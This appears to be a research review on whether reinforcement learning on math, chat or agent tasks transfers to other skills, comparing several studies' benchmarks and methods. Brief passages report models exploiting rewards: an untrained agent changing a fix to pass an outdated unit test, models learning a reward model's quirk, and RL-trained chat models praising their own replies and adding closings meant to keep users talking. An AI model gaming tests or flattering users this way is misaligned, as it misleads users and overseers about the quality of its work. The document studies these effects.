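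Those models differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues trained their own from Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw model, meaning one that has had only pretraining. It has 14 billion parameters. They used about 47,000 math problems. For RL the reward was whether the final answer was correct. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote out solutions to the problems, and the model learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. The RL model's index for the non-reasoning group works out as follows:

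| Benchmark | Before | After RL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 3.285 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 3.086 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 0.454 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 0.211 |
| **Math average** | | | **1.759** |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.820 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 0.093 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.012 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 0.140 |
| **Non-reasoning average** | | | **0.516** |

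TI_non = 0.516 / 1.759 × 100 ≈ 29.3. CoQA accounts for 88% of the total relative gain in the non-reasoning group, and without it the index would be 4.6. CoQA needs no math, and a raw model that answers only 10% of its questions correctly is probably bad at answering in the expected style, a skill that almost any training on questions and answers would improve.

The same thing happens in the other-reasoning group, where the paper's index is 79.6. Most of that comes from the planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The questions are multiple choice, and 10.7% is worse than guessing if they have the usual four options. Both SFT models also rose to nearly 70%. The gains on code (29.7% to 40.6%) and graduate science (42.6% to 57.7%) are better evidence of transfer because the base model already scored reasonably on both.

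### What SFT forgets

The SFT model that imitated long, reasoned solutions did nearly as well on math as the RL model, averaging 49.8% against 53.8%. But it became much worse at several tasks outside math. Its score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval, from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, from 67.7% to 38.2% on MC-TACO, from 10.0% to 1.7% on CoQA, and from 29.7% to 21.9% on code. Its score on graduate science rose to 55.9%.

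A second SFT model learned from short solutions that the teacher wrote with its reasoning mode switched off. It lost about 17 points on average in the non-reasoning group, while the first SFT model lost 25. But the second model's TI is −250, compared with −41 for the first, because TI divides by the math gain and the second model learned little math. A tiny math gain can produce a very large positive or negative TI, so TI is a poor way to rank models.

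Huan and colleagues then looked for the cause in how much training had changed the model. They gave the model the same questions before and after training and compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads. At each layer they reduced the hidden states to their two main directions of variation, then averaged the positions over all layers and measured the distance between the averages from before and after training. They also compared the model's predictions for each next word using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ (0 if they are the same).

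| | SFT, short solutions | SFT, reasoned solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state drift, math | 21.4 | 19.2 | 8.5 |
| Hidden-state drift, other reasoning | 10.9 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Hidden-state drift, non-reasoning | 113.7 | 38.2 | 36.9 |
| Change in average non-reasoning score | −17 | −25 | +8 |

RL changed the model least. On IFEval, the RL model's KL divergence from the base model was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the SFT model trained on short solutions. For a prompt requesting a resignation email with a title in angle brackets, RL changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the answer, mostly relevant ones. SFT changed 158, including many like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that are typical of math reasoning.

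Hidden-state drift doesn't predict the losses. On the non-reasoning group, RL and SFT on reasoned solutions caused nearly the same drift, but one model improved while the other lost 25 points. The SFT model with three times the drift lost less. Output drift is a better-supported explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter model by RL and by SFT on math, chemistry questions and tool use, then compared copies that had learned the new task equally well. Unlike the SFT copies, the RL copies kept nearly all of their earlier abilities. KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task alone, explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52.

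Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that RL trains a model on its own attempts, so it can only strengthen things the model was already somewhat likely to write, while SFT pulls it towards text somebody else wrote. To test this, they ran SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL, and this caused no more forgetting than RL did. Huan and colleagues have since come to the same view in the ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, which identifies training on the model's own outputs as the key to transfer, whether the method is RL or supervised learning.

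RL can cause forgetting too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the math problems from Huan and colleagues to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, with separate runs for RL and SFT. RL improved both models at math, but on many benchmarks outside math, one model improved while the other got worse. SFT made Gemma worse at every task outside math. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, a larger Qwen model whose solution style suits a smaller Qwen better than it suits Gemma.

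### Why the two studies disagree

Hu et al. and Huan et al. disagree less about math and code than their abstracts suggest. Both used LiveCodeBench, where math training raised the score by 2.8 points in the small model and 10.9 in the larger one. Both also found small changes in medicine. Scores changed by +2.0 and −2.8 points on Hu et al.'s two benchmarks and by +2.6 on Huan et al.'s healthcare exams. Much of the conflict comes from tests that only one group ran, especially FinBench in one study and CoQA and ACPBench in the other.

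The evidence that model size explains the rest is weak, although one model had 1.5 billion parameters and the other 14 billion. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family and found no trend towards better transfer. In Huan and colleagues' survey of released models, a 1.5-billion-parameter RL model had a TI_non of 104.5, and the only RL model with a negative index had 32 billion parameters. Size may still matter indirectly, by affecting what a model can do before RL starts.

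The results also depend on whether gains are measured in relative or absolute terms. When Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison of the 18 models with relative gains, the average change outside the training domain was +90.6%, compared with −3.19 points in absolute terms. Three models that improved from very low scores produced nearly all of that relative gain, and 11 of the 18 still got worse. For Huan and colleagues' RL model, measuring in points barely changes the index. The non-reasoning group gained 7.6 points, which is 29% of the 26.2 points gained in math. CoQA again provides most of the non-reasoning gain, with 18.2 of the 30.3 points across the four benchmarks. The choice of measure therefore explains some of the contrast between the two papers' headline results, but the RL model improved outside math on either measure.

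The best explanation for the different results is the starting model. Hu and colleagues deliberately looked for models whose base could already answer questions coherently, and the model in their controlled experiment had also learned to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Huan and colleagues started from a raw model that still had to learn how to answer questions. RL on math teaches some of that skill, which raises scores on every benchmark where the raw model was failing for lack of it. A model that already has the skill doesn't get this gain, so only the losses appear in its scores.

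Hu and colleagues' own results support this. When they repeated the math training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a different tuned model, performance outside math rose by 1.41 points instead of falling by 1.81. They stress that the gap between results inside and outside math stayed at about 5 points, but a developer cares whether performance outside math rises or falls. On the medical benchmark where the first model had lost ground, this one rose from 20.1% to 53.5% after training only on math. Math training can hardly have taught it medicine, so its low starting score probably had a cause other than missing medical knowledge.

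The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is the most direct test so far, because both models trained on the same math and moved in opposite directions. Qwen was raw and Gemma was tuned, but they also come from different companies, so the experiment doesn't isolate tuning as the cause. The 32-billion-parameter RL model with the negative index is a counterexample, since it started from a raw model. Training the raw and tuned versions of one model on the same problems would separate the effect of tuning from other differences between the models.

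Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why the starting model matters. They treat a model's answer as two choices, first a strategy and then the working. RL on math raises the probability of strategies that worked in training, and this carries over to a new task to the extent that the model represents that task as similar to the training problems. Let S be the strategies that training favours on the new task, M the strategies that actually work on it, and π₀ the base model's probabilities. After long training, the probability of picking a strategy that works is

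π₀(S and M) / π₀(S)

Suppose the base model would tackle a new problem by algebra half the time, by trying cases 30% of the time, and by recalling a fact 20% of the time, and math training leaves only algebra and trying cases, in the same proportions. On a task that requires trying cases, the probability of using that strategy rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. On a task that requires recall, the probability falls from 0.2 to 0, so the same training helps one task and hurts the other. Two models can get different results from the same data because they start with different strategy probabilities and may treat different tasks as similar. The account relies on strong simplifications, such as a fixed list of strategies, and Cheng and colleagues claim only that it matches the direction of their results.

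### How much skill the model needs first

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, varied the starting ability more systematically. They gave Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters a network of ten yes-or-no variables with all its probabilities, and asked for the distribution of one variable. The questions asked what to expect after observing another variable, what to expect after forcing it to a particular value, or what would have happened if it had been different. The models trained on 8,000 questions of one type and were then tested on all three types. The models trained with RLVR reasoned before answering, while those trained with SFT learned to state the answer directly, so the comparison is partly between reasoning and not reasoning.

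RLVR generalized to other question types better than SFT in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, but worse in the 3-billion model. Before training, the small models tried to work through the probabilities but rarely got them right, so RLVR had few successes to reward. Afterwards, they stated an answer without showing any working. Larger models made fewer derivation errors after RLVR and more often summed out one or two variables at a time instead of writing one huge sum. When models were trained and tested on the third question type, RLVR did worse than SFT at every size. None of the reviewed reasoning traces used the standard method for these questions, and describing it in the prompt barely helped. On the first two types, prompting the 32-billion model to reason, without either kind of training, beat SFT, which shows that much of the final performance was there before training.

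Starting with enough skill doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read the code of a function on strings of digits and find two inputs that produce a given output. A model can derive the inputs step by step from the code, or guess whole strings and test them. After RLVR, it derived the answer in 85% of cases and got about 90% right, including on functions it hadn't seen. Pang and Wang then made the tasks harder in the same format by asking for more solutions, longer strings, or both, or by using functions that change the length of the string. On all but the mildest of these changes, the model used derivation less than half the time. It guessed instead, often until it reached its length limit, and accuracy dropped to 6% on the functions that change length.

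The model had learned the right method and used it honestly in training, so this wasn't reward hacking. Nor was it a lack of ability. Mixing in an equal number of problems with only one correct input helped, since each step of a derivation is more certain in those problems. They were no harder, and they were less like the final test, which asked for several solutions. Even so, the model used derivation almost twice as often on the hard tasks and was much more accurate on them. Its accuracy on the original training tasks didn't change, so scores on those tasks could not have distinguished it from the model trained without the added problems.

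## Experiments moving from checkable answers to open-ended conversation

Conversation is a convenient test of whether skills transfer to work that has no answer key. Requests for meal plans, emails and explanations can have many good replies, and another language model can compare two replies in seconds. These comparisons give researchers a score, though it measures the judging model's preference rather than correctness.

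Two benchmarks recur in these experiments. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests and measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's reply to one from GPT-4 Turbo. It adjusts for length because judges tend to favour long replies. Arena-Hard compares the tested model's replies to 500 requests with those of an older GPT-4.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

A math-trained model and a chat-trained model usually differ in both their practice prompts and their kind of reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Shangjian Yin and three colleagues varied the two separately. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw 4-billion-parameter model, and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts with the same learning algorithm and settings. The math prompts were competition problems. The chat prompts came from a public collection of requests, only 4.4% of which concerned math or statistics. On the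 math prompts, the team used either a verifier or a reward model that never saw the correct answers.

| Training | MATH500 (math) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

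Chat training shows what direct practice achieves here, so it can serve as the yardstick for transfer from math. On Arena-Hard, math training with a verifier recovered

(64.2 − 26.5) / (79.4 − 26.5) = 37.7 / 52.9 ≈ 71%

of the gain from chat training. On AlpacaEval 2 it recovered 25.6 / 56.9 ≈ 45%. When Yin and colleagues repeated the runs on a raw model with 8 billion parameters, the shares were 59% and 43%.

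In the other direction, chat training recovered 93% of math training's gain on MATH500 and 98% of its gain on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It recovered 61% of the gain on the AIME exams, which are much harder.

### Why math gains were easier to get than chat gains

A verifier gives two solutions that end in the same number the same score even if one is clear and the other muddled, so training on that score doesn't directly reward replies that are clearer or better suited to the person asking. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may also capture some aspects of correctness, which would explain why it could replace the answer check with little loss.

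This model also needed little data to improve at math. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH500 from 71.6 to 76.4, and 5,000 prompts raised it only to 79.2. Over the same range, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.8 to 61.2. The larger sets also brought more training steps, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gains. If almost any sensible training produces most of a gain, the choice of reward matters little. Longer training on harder problems might favour math practice more clearly, as the AIME result hints.

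Replacing the verifier with a reward model wasn't enough to produce good chat. On math prompts, the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard difference may be noise, since two runs of one set-up with different random seeds differed by up to about 2 points on most benchmarks. The team also trained on questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly science but including some business and history. On these, the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8 on Arena-Hard, possibly because correct answers about economics, for example, can differ in more ways that matter to a reader than correct solutions to a competition problem. With the reward model, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose from 34.3 on math prompts to 47.8 on the mixed subjects, 54.0 on an equal blend of math and chat, and 61.2 on chat alone. The design can't completely isolate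 the effect of chat prompts, since no verifier can score them.

Training on far more checkable questions didn't close the gap either. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with verifiable rewards on 230,000 questions across many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Yin's math run reached almost the same scores with 5,000 prompts, and the 1,000-prompt chat run beat General-Reasoner-4B on AlpacaEval 2. The commenter who debated Leech guessed that verifiable practice needs 3 to 10 times as many samples as direct practice. General-Reasoner-4B fell short with 230 times as many prompts as the chat run, but the guess was about two much more similar tasks.

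The order of training also matters. A model trained on math first and chat second scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either kind of training alone, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Training the chat-trained model on math with a verifier lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2 and hardly changed its Arena-Hard score. This negative transfer wouldn't have shown up in the runs that started from a raw model, which has little conversational ability to lose.

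### How much of the jump is learning to answer

Some of Qwen3-4B-Base's replies were bad for simple reasons, such as failing to stop. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard replies ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after math training. Math training corrects this quickly because a response that never reaches a final answer scores 0. The timing fits this explanation, since the math run made 89% of its eventual AlpacaEval 2 gain in the first 5 of its 15 passes, while the chat run's score was still rising steeply at the end.

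Yin and colleagues ran a better test by starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions. Math training with a verifier raised its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.8 to 23.3. Chat training raised them to 45.9 and 35.1, so the gains from math training were 6% and 17% as large. If the same shares applied to Qwen3-4B-Base, math training would have added about 3 points on Arena-Hard instead of 38, and about 10 on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 26. By this rough estimate, 60% to 90% of Qwen's gains from math training came from the base model learning to answer properly.

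Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, report results that support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,000 example responses, then trained copies of it with RL on either math alone or chat alone. Math training raised its MATH-500 score from 18.8 to 24.7, but its chat scores stayed flat or fell slightly. They also tested a base Qwen2.5-7B that another team had trained on math using RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and found large chat gains. For each model, the table gives the chat gain from math training as a share of the gain from chat training. The WildBench column uses a benchmark of 1,024 real user requests, on which a judge model scores responses against checklists.

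| Starting model | State before RL | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Raw | 45% | 71% | |
| Qwen3-8B | Raw | 43% | 59% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Raw | 62% | | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tuned | 17% | 6% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tuned | −5% | | −1% |

The two groups used different judges, so only the shares are comparable, not the raw scores behind them.

Every raw model in the table is a Qwen and every tuned one is a Llama, the same kind of confound that left the earlier comparison of Qwen and Gemma unresolved. The Llama models also gained less on math (3.2 and 5.9 points, against 8.2 and 14.0 for the two Qwen3 models), so they may have learned less from the training. The form of a reply can't be the full explanation, because when Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, which should teach that form, its Arena-Hard score fell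 from 26.5 to 12.6.

The finding that chat training nearly matches math training on math is also less certain than it looked. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, chat training raised the MATH-500 score of the model that reasons before replying only from 18.8 to 19.4, about a tenth of the gain from math training. For a version that replies directly, chat training produced about two thirds of the gain from math training.

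### Swapping the thinking between models

A final score doesn't show which part of a response improved. Reasoning models first write out their thinking and then write a reply, and Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, tested the two parts separately. In their cross-generation test, one model writes the thinking, and another reads it and writes the reply. If the thinking decides the outcome, a weak model given a strong model's thinking should do about as well as the strong one. They used three Qwen3 models of different sizes on 200 hard math problems and on AlpacaEval 2. The smallest and largest gave these results:

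| Thinking by | Reply by | Math accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model | 1.7B model | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| 8B model | 1.7B model | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| 1.7B model | 8B model | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| 8B model | 8B model | 83.5 | 67.7 |

Better thinking added 15.5 points on math and 10.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Using a better model to write the reply added 15.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but nothing on math.

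The title is stronger than this evidence supports. Better thinking still helped a good deal on general requests, and the three models differ in size as well as in whatever training they had. No experiment in the paper compares one model's thinking on general requests before and after RLVR. The evidence supports only a narrower conclusion, that good thinking is nearly enough for a good math answer but only part of what makes a good chat reply, which limits how much better thinking can improve chat.

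Li and colleagues also measured this link within a single model. For each question, they sampled eight passages of thinking and eight replies to each passage. On math, fewer than 5% of replies differed in correctness from the majority of replies to the same thinking. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in many fields, scores usually varied more among replies to the same thinking than between passages of thinking.

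Li and colleagues next trained models directly on ExpertQA with a reward model. They then paired each model's thinking from before training with its way of replying from after training, and vice versa. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, training raised the average reward by 0.0340. New thinking with the old way of replying raised it by only 0.0007, while old thinking with the new way of replying raised it by 0.0306. They call this thinking stagnation and argue that a model can raise its reward on general questions by polishing the reply, so training never pushes it to think better. Two models from other families stagnated less. New thinking alone raised their rewards by 7% and 11%, compared with 19% and 16% for new replies alone.

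The comparison with math is weaker than the paper suggests. After math training, new thinking alone raised accuracy by 7.60 points and new replies alone by 7.45, so both parts had improved about equally. The set-up capped thinking at 2,047 tokens (words or pieces of words) and allowed up to 1,280 more for the reply, so the reply may have been able to finish a derivation that the thinking had left incomplete.

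The remedy, Separated Thinking And Response Training (START), has two stages. The first updates the model only through the words of its thinking, and the second trains on both the thinking and the reply as usual. On ExpertQA, START reached a reward of 0.2201 against 0.2182 for ordinary training, and its replies won 59% of direct comparisons. START also raised the share of thinking passages that considered who the user was or what they needed from 55% to 90%.

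The first stage also changes the replies, because the same weights produce the thinking and the reply. After that stage, new replies to old thinking had gained 0.0055 in reward, and old replies with new thinking had gained 0.0046. START improves the thinking more than ordinary training does, but its overall gain in reward is only about 6% larger.

### Thinking trained on chat requests

Bhaskar and colleagues are more optimistic about thinking in chat, provided the model is trained to do it there. In their method, RL with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and a reward model scores only the reply. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on about 7,500 real user requests, and for each one trained a counterpart in the same way but without the thinking.

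In every pair trained with the main algorithm, the thinking model scored higher on chat than its non-thinking counterpart. The best thinking model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 50.4 on WildBench, against 45.6 and 42.0 for its counterpart. Models that other teams had trained to reason about math did much worse. The strongest, OpenThinker2-7B, scored 47.7 and 15.8. However, several of these models, including OpenThinker2-7B, had learned largely by imitating a stronger model, not by RLVR.

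Planning before replying helped only models that had learned how to plan for open-ended requests. Without that training, telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan first lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.0 to 21.8. This counts against the simplest form of the argument that general habits from math and code should improve open-ended work on their own. After RLMT, the best model tended to list a request's constraints, group its ideas by theme, and revise earlier parts of its plan.

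These results are compatible with the thinking stagnation that Li and colleagues describe, because a model can benefit from thinking even if RL mostly improves its replies. In Bhaskar and colleagues' data, the thinking models often outscored their non-thinking counterparts on chat before RL began. RL widened the lead in four of six pairings and narrowed it in the other two, so it doesn't always improve the thinking by much.

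The choice of reward model may also explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used ArmoRM. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced their usual reward model with ArmoRM, the thinking model's average chat score dropped from 35.4 to 14.8. Stagnation under a weak reward model might not persist under a stronger one.

### Small models and judges with tastes of their own

All three studies, not only Yin's, are limited because they use small models, single replies and no tools. An agent that chooses a research team's next experiment has to read logs, weigh costs and deal with the consequences of its choice, and preference comparisons between two chat replies test little of that.

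The judges are language models, and they may give high scores to the same traits as the reward models do. If so, the results overstate the gains from chat training and understate the share that math training recovers. When Yin and colleagues rescored the chat and math runs with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ranking stayed the same, but the chat run's lead on Arena-Hard fell from 15.2 points to 7.7. They didn't rescore the base model, so the 71% and 45% figures rest on the first judge alone. Length and formatting explain little of the 15.2-point lead, which was still 14.2 points after adjusting for them.

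Bhaskar and colleagues showed how readily a model learns a reward model's quirks by adding a bonus to the reward whenever a reply contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the thinking model's replies contained it, compared with 19% for the version without thinking, which caught up by step 100. Training with the normal reward also made both versions more likely to praise their own replies and to close with an offer meant to keep the user talking. Both habits grew more in the thinking model.

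They also ranked replies to 50 WildBench requests by hand, without knowing which model had written which. The thinking model beat its twin on 31 of the 50 (62%), too few to rule out chance. Both models were chat-trained. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues had people compare a math-trained model with a chat-trained one, so the measured gap between those two kinds of model depends entirely on model judges.

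## Experiments with agents placed in unfamiliar environments

Unlike the models in the chat experiments, which wrote a single reply, an agent has to stay on task over dozens of steps, in an environment with its own tools, feedback and final check. To see whether agent skills carry over, researchers train a model in some environments and test it in others. The results vary widely. One large model trained only on office tasks got better at programming, while small models trained in a single simulated world gained little in other worlds and sometimes got worse there.

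### From office tasks to code

Surge AI argued that all agent tasks share one loop, based on an experiment with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* describes the 363 training tasks the company assembled, in 27 categories including spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and file handling. None involved software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls. Each task had a Python program that inspected the final state, such as the contents of a file the agent had to produce, and counted how many criteria that state met.

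The model rarely completed any of these tasks before training, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given RL little to work with. Surge therefore began with imitation. It had a stronger open model, Kimi K2.6, attempt the training tasks, kept 3,000 attempts that scored above 0.9, and trained Qwen to reproduce them. It then ran RL on the same 363 tasks with partial credit. If g is the share of criteria an attempt met, the reward was

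r = g if g ≥ 0.5, and r = max(g, e) if g < 0.5

where e is a minimum payment for effort: 0.05 for each tool call up to six, 0.05 for ending normally, and 0.05 for using several different tools. An attempt that met 2 of 10 criteria, called one tool six times and ended normally earned 0.35 instead of 0.2. Surge had tried scoring each opening stretch of an attempt separately, but the model learned to do well on those stretches and neglected to finish the job.

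The company tested the model, before and after training, on 40 held-out office tasks and five benchmarks that other groups maintain. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 applications, τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations, and BFCL-V4 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2 covers difficult command-line work.

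| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about 42 more solved tasks out of 731. However, scores fell slightly on BFCL-V4's hallucination tests.

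Surge also compared how the model worked on the 731 software tasks before and after training. The share of runs in which it used a standard test runner rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It made about as many calls to read files and search the code (23.9 per task, compared with 25.6 before), but the share of retrieved text it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Its patches added 112 lines on average, down from 416, and the files they changed overlapped more with those changed by the reference solutions. Smaller patches aren't always better, and a few very large ones could have inflated the earlier average. The rise in testing is harder to dismiss, because testing wasn't part of the reward.

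### One bug before and after training

One of the software tasks concerned a parser for CLIXML, a text format that PowerShell uses to pass data around. The parser had to decode escaped characters while preserving control characters such as carriage returns and line feeds. Before the office training, the model wrote code that did this, but then changed it to pass an old unit test that required the parser to strip a trailing line ending. The change violated an explicit requirement of the task. After training, the model recognised that the test reflected the old behaviour and kept the line ending.

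Surge AI pairs this with an office task in which the agent had to plan a student's schedule using only second-year courses. Before training, the model correctly flagged STAT1010 as a first-year course but later chose it as an elective while fixing an overloaded semester. The trained model picked a valid course and moved another one to fix the overload. In both cases, the untrained model solved a local problem by breaking a requirement it had already understood.

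The CLIXML case is unusually relevant to open-ended work because the agent had to decide that a failing test was wrong. An agent that had learned only to make tests pass would have made the same mistake as the untrained model. But the benchmark still had a grader to check which parser was right, and no such grader exists for choosing which experiment to run.

Surge also drew these examples mainly from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to find where the two attempts diverged, and its researchers checked the proposed explanations against the raw records. This can show how the model improved, but a balanced account would also examine tasks that the model passed before training and failed afterwards, where a habit such as distrusting old tests might have done harm.

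### How far the result reaches

Surge trained the model once and reports no confidence intervals. If the two sets of results on SWE-Bench Pro were independent, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 2.2 points, so the 5.8-point gain is probably not due to which tasks the benchmark contains. The 2.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 might be due to the choice of tasks. These estimates don't account for differences between training runs, which were large when Hu and colleagues repeated their math training.

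The experiment also can't separate the effects of imitation from those of RL, because Surge didn't test a copy of the model that had only imitated Kimi. The habit of checking work could have come from Kimi's 3,000 attempts. The effort reward is another confounder, since it directly rewarded making calls and finishing normally, and Surge didn't run the training without it. In an earlier evaluation, the model's score on Toolathlon's office category rose from 0.0% to 16.5%, perhaps partly because it had started to finish tasks it used to abandon.

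Toolathlon isn't a fully unfamiliar environment either. The training tasks reused some of its tool servers, and Surge looked at its leaderboard when choosing which model to train and which to imitate. The two software benchmarks are cleaner evidence, but programs graded the work in both training and testing, so the main question is what kind of transfer they measure. The model was also trained on office work and tested on code, while developers mostly want to know whether skills transfer from code to office work. This result doesn't establish that they do, since the math and code experiments gave different answers depending on which subject came first. Surge's commercial interest in broad transfer is another reason for caution.

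Training on the same 363 tasks a second and third time made the model worse, which Surge takes as a sign that new tasks help more than repetition.

### Small models in simulated worlds

Surge could not compare a gain of 5.8 points with the gain from training directly on software. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, make that comparison for simpler tasks. They used two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each by RL in each of five text environments. Then they tested every copy in all five. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its last two columns are calculated from the scores in the paper.

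| Environment | Before training (%) | After training in it (%) | Average change after training in one of the others (points) | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +3.9 | 7% |
| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | −0.1 | 0% |
| TextCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +4.2 | 9% |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 26.6 | 92.0 | −1.4 | −2% |
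| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0 | 88.8 | +10.6 | 49% |

Training in one environment raised scores there by 41.5 points on average and scores in other environments by 3.4 points, about 8% as much. The smaller model gained a similar 3.3 points in other environments. Leech's guess of under 10% spillover was about tasks that no program can check, but transfer was under 10% here even though a program scores every environment.

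Those percentages probably understate how much general skill the models learned. Much of a 65-point gain in ALFWorld must come from learning which commands ALFWorld accepts, and a model could not learn that in any other environment. Skills carried over easily within one environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

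Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, the best transfer between environments, because both tasks involve search. Before this training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. Afterwards it searched for the key details and picked out the right product from a long page.

In the worst case, training in BabyAI cut the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list and then struggled where it had to work out the actions itself. That may be part of the reason, but the environment alone can't explain the drop, because the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training.

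Training a model in several environments one after another worked better. An agent that learned WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9% from TextCraft alone, and it kept nearly all of its WebShop skill. Training in all five environments in sequence did about as well as mixing them. These results fit Patel's view that developers need an environment for each skill better than Amodei's hope that enough environments will produce general ability, though five is very few for testing Amodei's idea. Adding a second environment could also reduce the first one's benefit to a third. Training on TextCraft alone raised the WebShop score to 38.3%, but the score fell to 23.0% when BabyAI training followed.

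An environment can also become unfamiliar when its subject stays the same but its tools change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by imitation and another by RL on simple questions about places and distances, until both did nearly perfectly. They then replaced meaningful tool names with random ones, gave a familiar tool a new description that forbade its use, and changed the factor in a calculation from 0.5 to 0.1. Both versions got worse. The imitation-trained agent relied on names it had memorised. The RL agent paid more attention to what a tool did, but tended to miss when it had reached the limits of what the tools could do. For a research agent, that weakness matters more than trouble with renamed tools, since part of choosing experiments is noticing when the available equipment isn't enough to answer the question.

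### When practice makes other tasks worse

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports losses more often than gains. The agents started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) or Sokoban (a puzzle of pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck). The plain model scored near zero in WebShop and SciWorld, so a decline there would have been impossible to see. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting versions. One had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The other learned from expert demonstrations in SciWorld, mixed with its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld.

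Each version was trained in one environment, in three runs of 150 steps each, and tested in the others. Success in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points. In unfamiliar environments, it fell in 16 of 18 comparisons, and the average change across all 18 was a 6-point drop.

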